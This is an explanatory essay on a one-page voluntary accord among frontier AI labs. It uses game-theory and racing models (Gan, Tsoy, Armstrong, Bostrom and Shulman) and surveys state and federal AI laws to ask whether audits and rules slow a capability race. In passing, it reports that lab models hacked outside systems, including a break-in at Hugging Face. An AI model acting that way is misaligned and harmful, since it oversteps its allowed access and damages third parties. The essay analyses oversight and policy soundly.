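The accord fits on one page, and its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quotes the official text and describes the four layers of control that each company agrees to set up:

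1. internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies say they are "committed to doing this" and add that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast a lab develops its models, and it doesn't require the companies to publish what their auditors find. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

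The September text had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

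Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators in by November, so the third layer may change little at either company. The second layer depends on whether managers listen to the internal team. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

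### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs are each considering the same safety measure. Adopting it would cost a lab $5 million and save each of the two labs $4 million, because an accident at either one would hurt both.

| | Lab B adopts | Lab B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A adopts | A +3, B +3 | A −1, B +4 |
| Lab A doesn't adopt | A +4, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If both labs adopt, each saves 4 from its own adoption and 4 from the other's, and pays 5, so it gains 3. But whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it doesn't adopt, and the same is true for B. So neither adopts, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears over filters.

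If the measure costs 3, labs will adopt it despite competition, because a lab gains 1 by adopting it alone and each lab gains 5 if both do. In this game, a lab will adopt any measure that costs less than 4 without an agreement. An agreement makes a difference only if the measure costs between 4 and 8, because above 8 it isn't worthwhile for the labs even if both adopt it.

Competition for customers can also make a cheap measure fail. If the measure costs 3 but also delays the lab's next model, the lab might lose 2 in sales to its rival. A lab that adopts alone then loses 1 (4 − 3 − 2), while its rival gains 6 (4 + 2). If both labs adopt, neither loses sales and each gains 5 (4 + 4 − 3), but either could get 6 by dropping the measure while the other keeps it.

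A promise doesn't change these payoffs. In the original game, a penalty of more than 1 for not adopting would be enough to make both labs adopt. Audits might also be enough if the labs play the game every quarter and can see each other's results. A lab that secretly dropped the measure would gain 4 instead of 3 that quarter, but its rival would then drop the measure too, and both would get nothing from then on. A lab would benefit from cheating only if it valued next quarter's payoff less than 25% as much as this quarter's. However, the accord doesn't require labs to disclose their audit results to rivals.

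The game also leaves out effects on the public. A measure that costs the lab that adopts it 10 but saves each of the two labs 4 and the public 50 is worth having. Yet each lab loses 2 even if both adopt it, so the labs would have no financial reason to include it in an accord.

### Three labs in a race

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In their model, teams can skimp on safety to finish first, and the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster for everyone. In November 2026, Gan published a model of how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule.

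It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do machine learning engineering by itself and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. The first labs to finish are more likely to win commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

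Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means more months with dangerous models in use. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning matters more. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

A lab that finishes a month later loses 0.25% of its expected value because the reward comes later, and another 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. The delay also reduces the risk, but only by a third as much as if all three labs had waited.

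Let V be the reduction in total risk when every lab waits one more month. (Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H.) Let N be the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start and π the prize's share of everything the labs could win. A racing lab waits only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

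Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the month is worth it if V ≥ r = 0.25%. A month of delay therefore has to reduce the risk 33 times as much before racing labs will accept it. These are Gan's main results:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
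| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% can still be a large amount of computing power, because each lab's computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, a lab would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research in its first month. Six years of such growth is a strong assumption. The fourth row is probably a better guide to what a government might attempt, and its benefit is much smaller.

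The number of labs also matters. Two racing labs take nearly 28 months and face a 53% risk, while four or five put as much computing as they can into research and face an 81% risk.

### Why audits alone don't slow the race

An audit can make a lab more careful, but it doesn't change what the lab gains from finishing first. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. American coal miners may have responded similarly when compensation laws made accidents less costly for them.

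If auditors could get every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise the share they spend on research to 75%, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the labs' speed.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. That is right within the model, but a fall from 75% to 54% would still be an enormous benefit. Gan acknowledges that the model can't show how well the accord's audits would work. Random safety inspections made American workplaces somewhat safer, but those inspectors worked for the government and could fine the firms.

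If one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but only briefly and after accidents, which is a much smaller sacrifice than going slowly for years.

The only other thing that slows the race in Gan's model is every lab publishing its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. But the published research would also reach people who want to misuse it and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A common rule would have a similar problem with foreign rivals, since it would bind only American labs.

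### What goes into the 18 and the 69

The 18 months are an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same scenario supplied the 75% chance of catastrophe, the three companies and an estimate that strict safety reviews would cut the chance to 40%. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing on research, and chose the value of κ to produce that share. The model therefore calculates how far a common rule would slow labs that race this fast, but it can't show that real labs do.

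Other inputs are also assumptions, including the growth rate of computing, a 3% annual discount rate and a prize worth half of what the labs could win. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates.

The most important assumption may be that safety researchers learn useful things while they wait. Without that learning, delay only prolongs the exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. People who think researchers can learn how to align advanced AI only by building it should therefore expect a speed limit to help much less.

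Some of the results hold under large changes to the inputs. If the race took 36 months, a common rule would lengthen it to 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the rule would cut it to 3.8%. But if that chance is below about 12%, Gan can't fit the model to the assumed racing speed, because labs in the model would go faster than that even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, though not for a full-speed race, where the danger should be higher. Much therefore depends on the chance of catastrophe at full speed, which nobody knows.

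The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, and each picks one research share at the start and keeps it, although a real lab can watch its rivals and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. According to Gan's summary, the firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. The labs in Gan's model still race at a 75% risk. Labs that could see a disaster approaching might therefore slow down without a law.

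The two models also have different implications for openness. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, which is an argument for sharing audit results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. It might be best for auditors to tell rivals whether a lab has kept its safety promises but not how capable its AI systems are.

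### When competition makes AI safer

Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, while the provider loses nothing directly. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, and each extra batch of training data prevents fewer accidents than the last.

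Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. The numbers in this example are invented, but the profits follow Tsoy's formula for two firms with similar products. Each agency starts with a profit of $3.6 million, and safety training would cut its running costs, including the cost of accidents, by a fifth.

| | Trained agency's profit | Untrained agency's profit |
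|---|---|---|
| Neither trains its chatbot | – | $3.6 million |
| One does | $6.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Both do | $5.2 million | – |

These profits are before training costs. An agency that trains its chatbot can charge less and take customers from the other, so it would pay up to $2.8 million for training that raises their combined profit by only $1.9 million. If the training costs $2 million, both agencies buy it and each ends up with $3.2 million, less than it started with. This is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse, because competition leads the agencies to buy more safety than they would choose together. Their customers get lower prices and fewer accidents.

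The provider may invest too little in safety training because the training helps every agency, but the provider earns only the share of the benefit it can negotiate in fees. If $3 million of training would save the agencies $4 million and the provider could charge them for half of that, it would lose $1 million on the training. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, though a very strict minimum could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

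Gan and Tsoy reach opposite conclusions about competition largely because they make different assumptions about who is harmed. A travel agency is harmed by its chatbot's mistakes, so it keeps the benefit of preventing them. When one of Gan's labs slows down, two-thirds of the benefit to the labs goes to its rivals. Similarly, the safety work of Tsoy's provider mostly benefits other companies.

Tsoy and Gan also consider different kinds of safety. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, so the only alignment tax on agencies is the cost of the training. In Gan's model, the main way to reduce the danger is to go slower, and a lab that does so gives up its chance of the prize. An AI company can be in both situations at once, competing to sell a model that makes fewer mistakes in customers' contracts while racing to build the next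 model before anyone else.

### Binding rules in the states and in Congress

New York, California and Illinois have already passed laws for large AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals.

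| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, safety team, outside auditor, board committee |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
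| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Federal regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside labs, developer liability, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

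The state laws mostly require labs to disclose information, and disclosure seems to have worked for coal mines. But mine owners had to disclose what government inspectors had found, whereas a lab writes its own safety framework and can promise less if it expects someone to hold it to its promises. The Illinois audits may help with this, though the first won't come until 2028.

In the two-lab game, a penalty deters a lab if it exceeds what the lab gains by breaking the rule. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A lab whose new model brings in $30 million a day would earn $1 million in 48 minutes. A lab might file a report on time to avoid the fine, but it wouldn't delay a launch.

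All three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Having a model blocked would hurt a lab far more than such a fine. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model sold in the United States, so a careful lab would be less likely to lose customers to a careless one. But a lab could still use an unapproved model for its own research, and the labs in Gan's model are racing in research.

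Some labs say they want federal rules. In June 2026, OpenAI published *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that many of the building blocks already exist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that it appeared the same week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders. A lab might sincerely want such rules, since each lab in the two-lab game gains 3 from a rule that binds both. But a large lab could also favor a rule because smaller rivals would struggle to afford to comply, and an industry proposal is unlikely to include measures that protect the public at the labs' expense.

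### Liability and speed limits

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In the two-lab game, liability could lead both labs to adopt the safety measure without a regulator having to know which measures are worthwhile. The measure costs a lab 5 and prevents 8 of harm, half of it to the other lab. If the law makes each lab pay for all the harm its models cause, a lab that adopts the measure saves 8, for a net gain of 3, whatever its rival does. In the profit model, liability raises φ, the firm's share of the harm, to 1.

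Real liability would fall short of that. A court is unlikely to make a lab compensate other labs for the public fear or new rules that follow its accident, and no lab can pay more than it is worth.

A lab that took full account of the danger it added would still want to finish first. Gan works through a version of the model in which each lab counts all of the risk that its own research adds, instead of a third, but still competes for the prize. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, which is a large improvement for a rule that isn't about speed but well above the 6% under a common rule.

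Labs would find it hard to set a speed limit among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards could raise antitrust concerns. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and is the closest of these proposals to Gan's common rule. However, it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole race in Gan's scenario.
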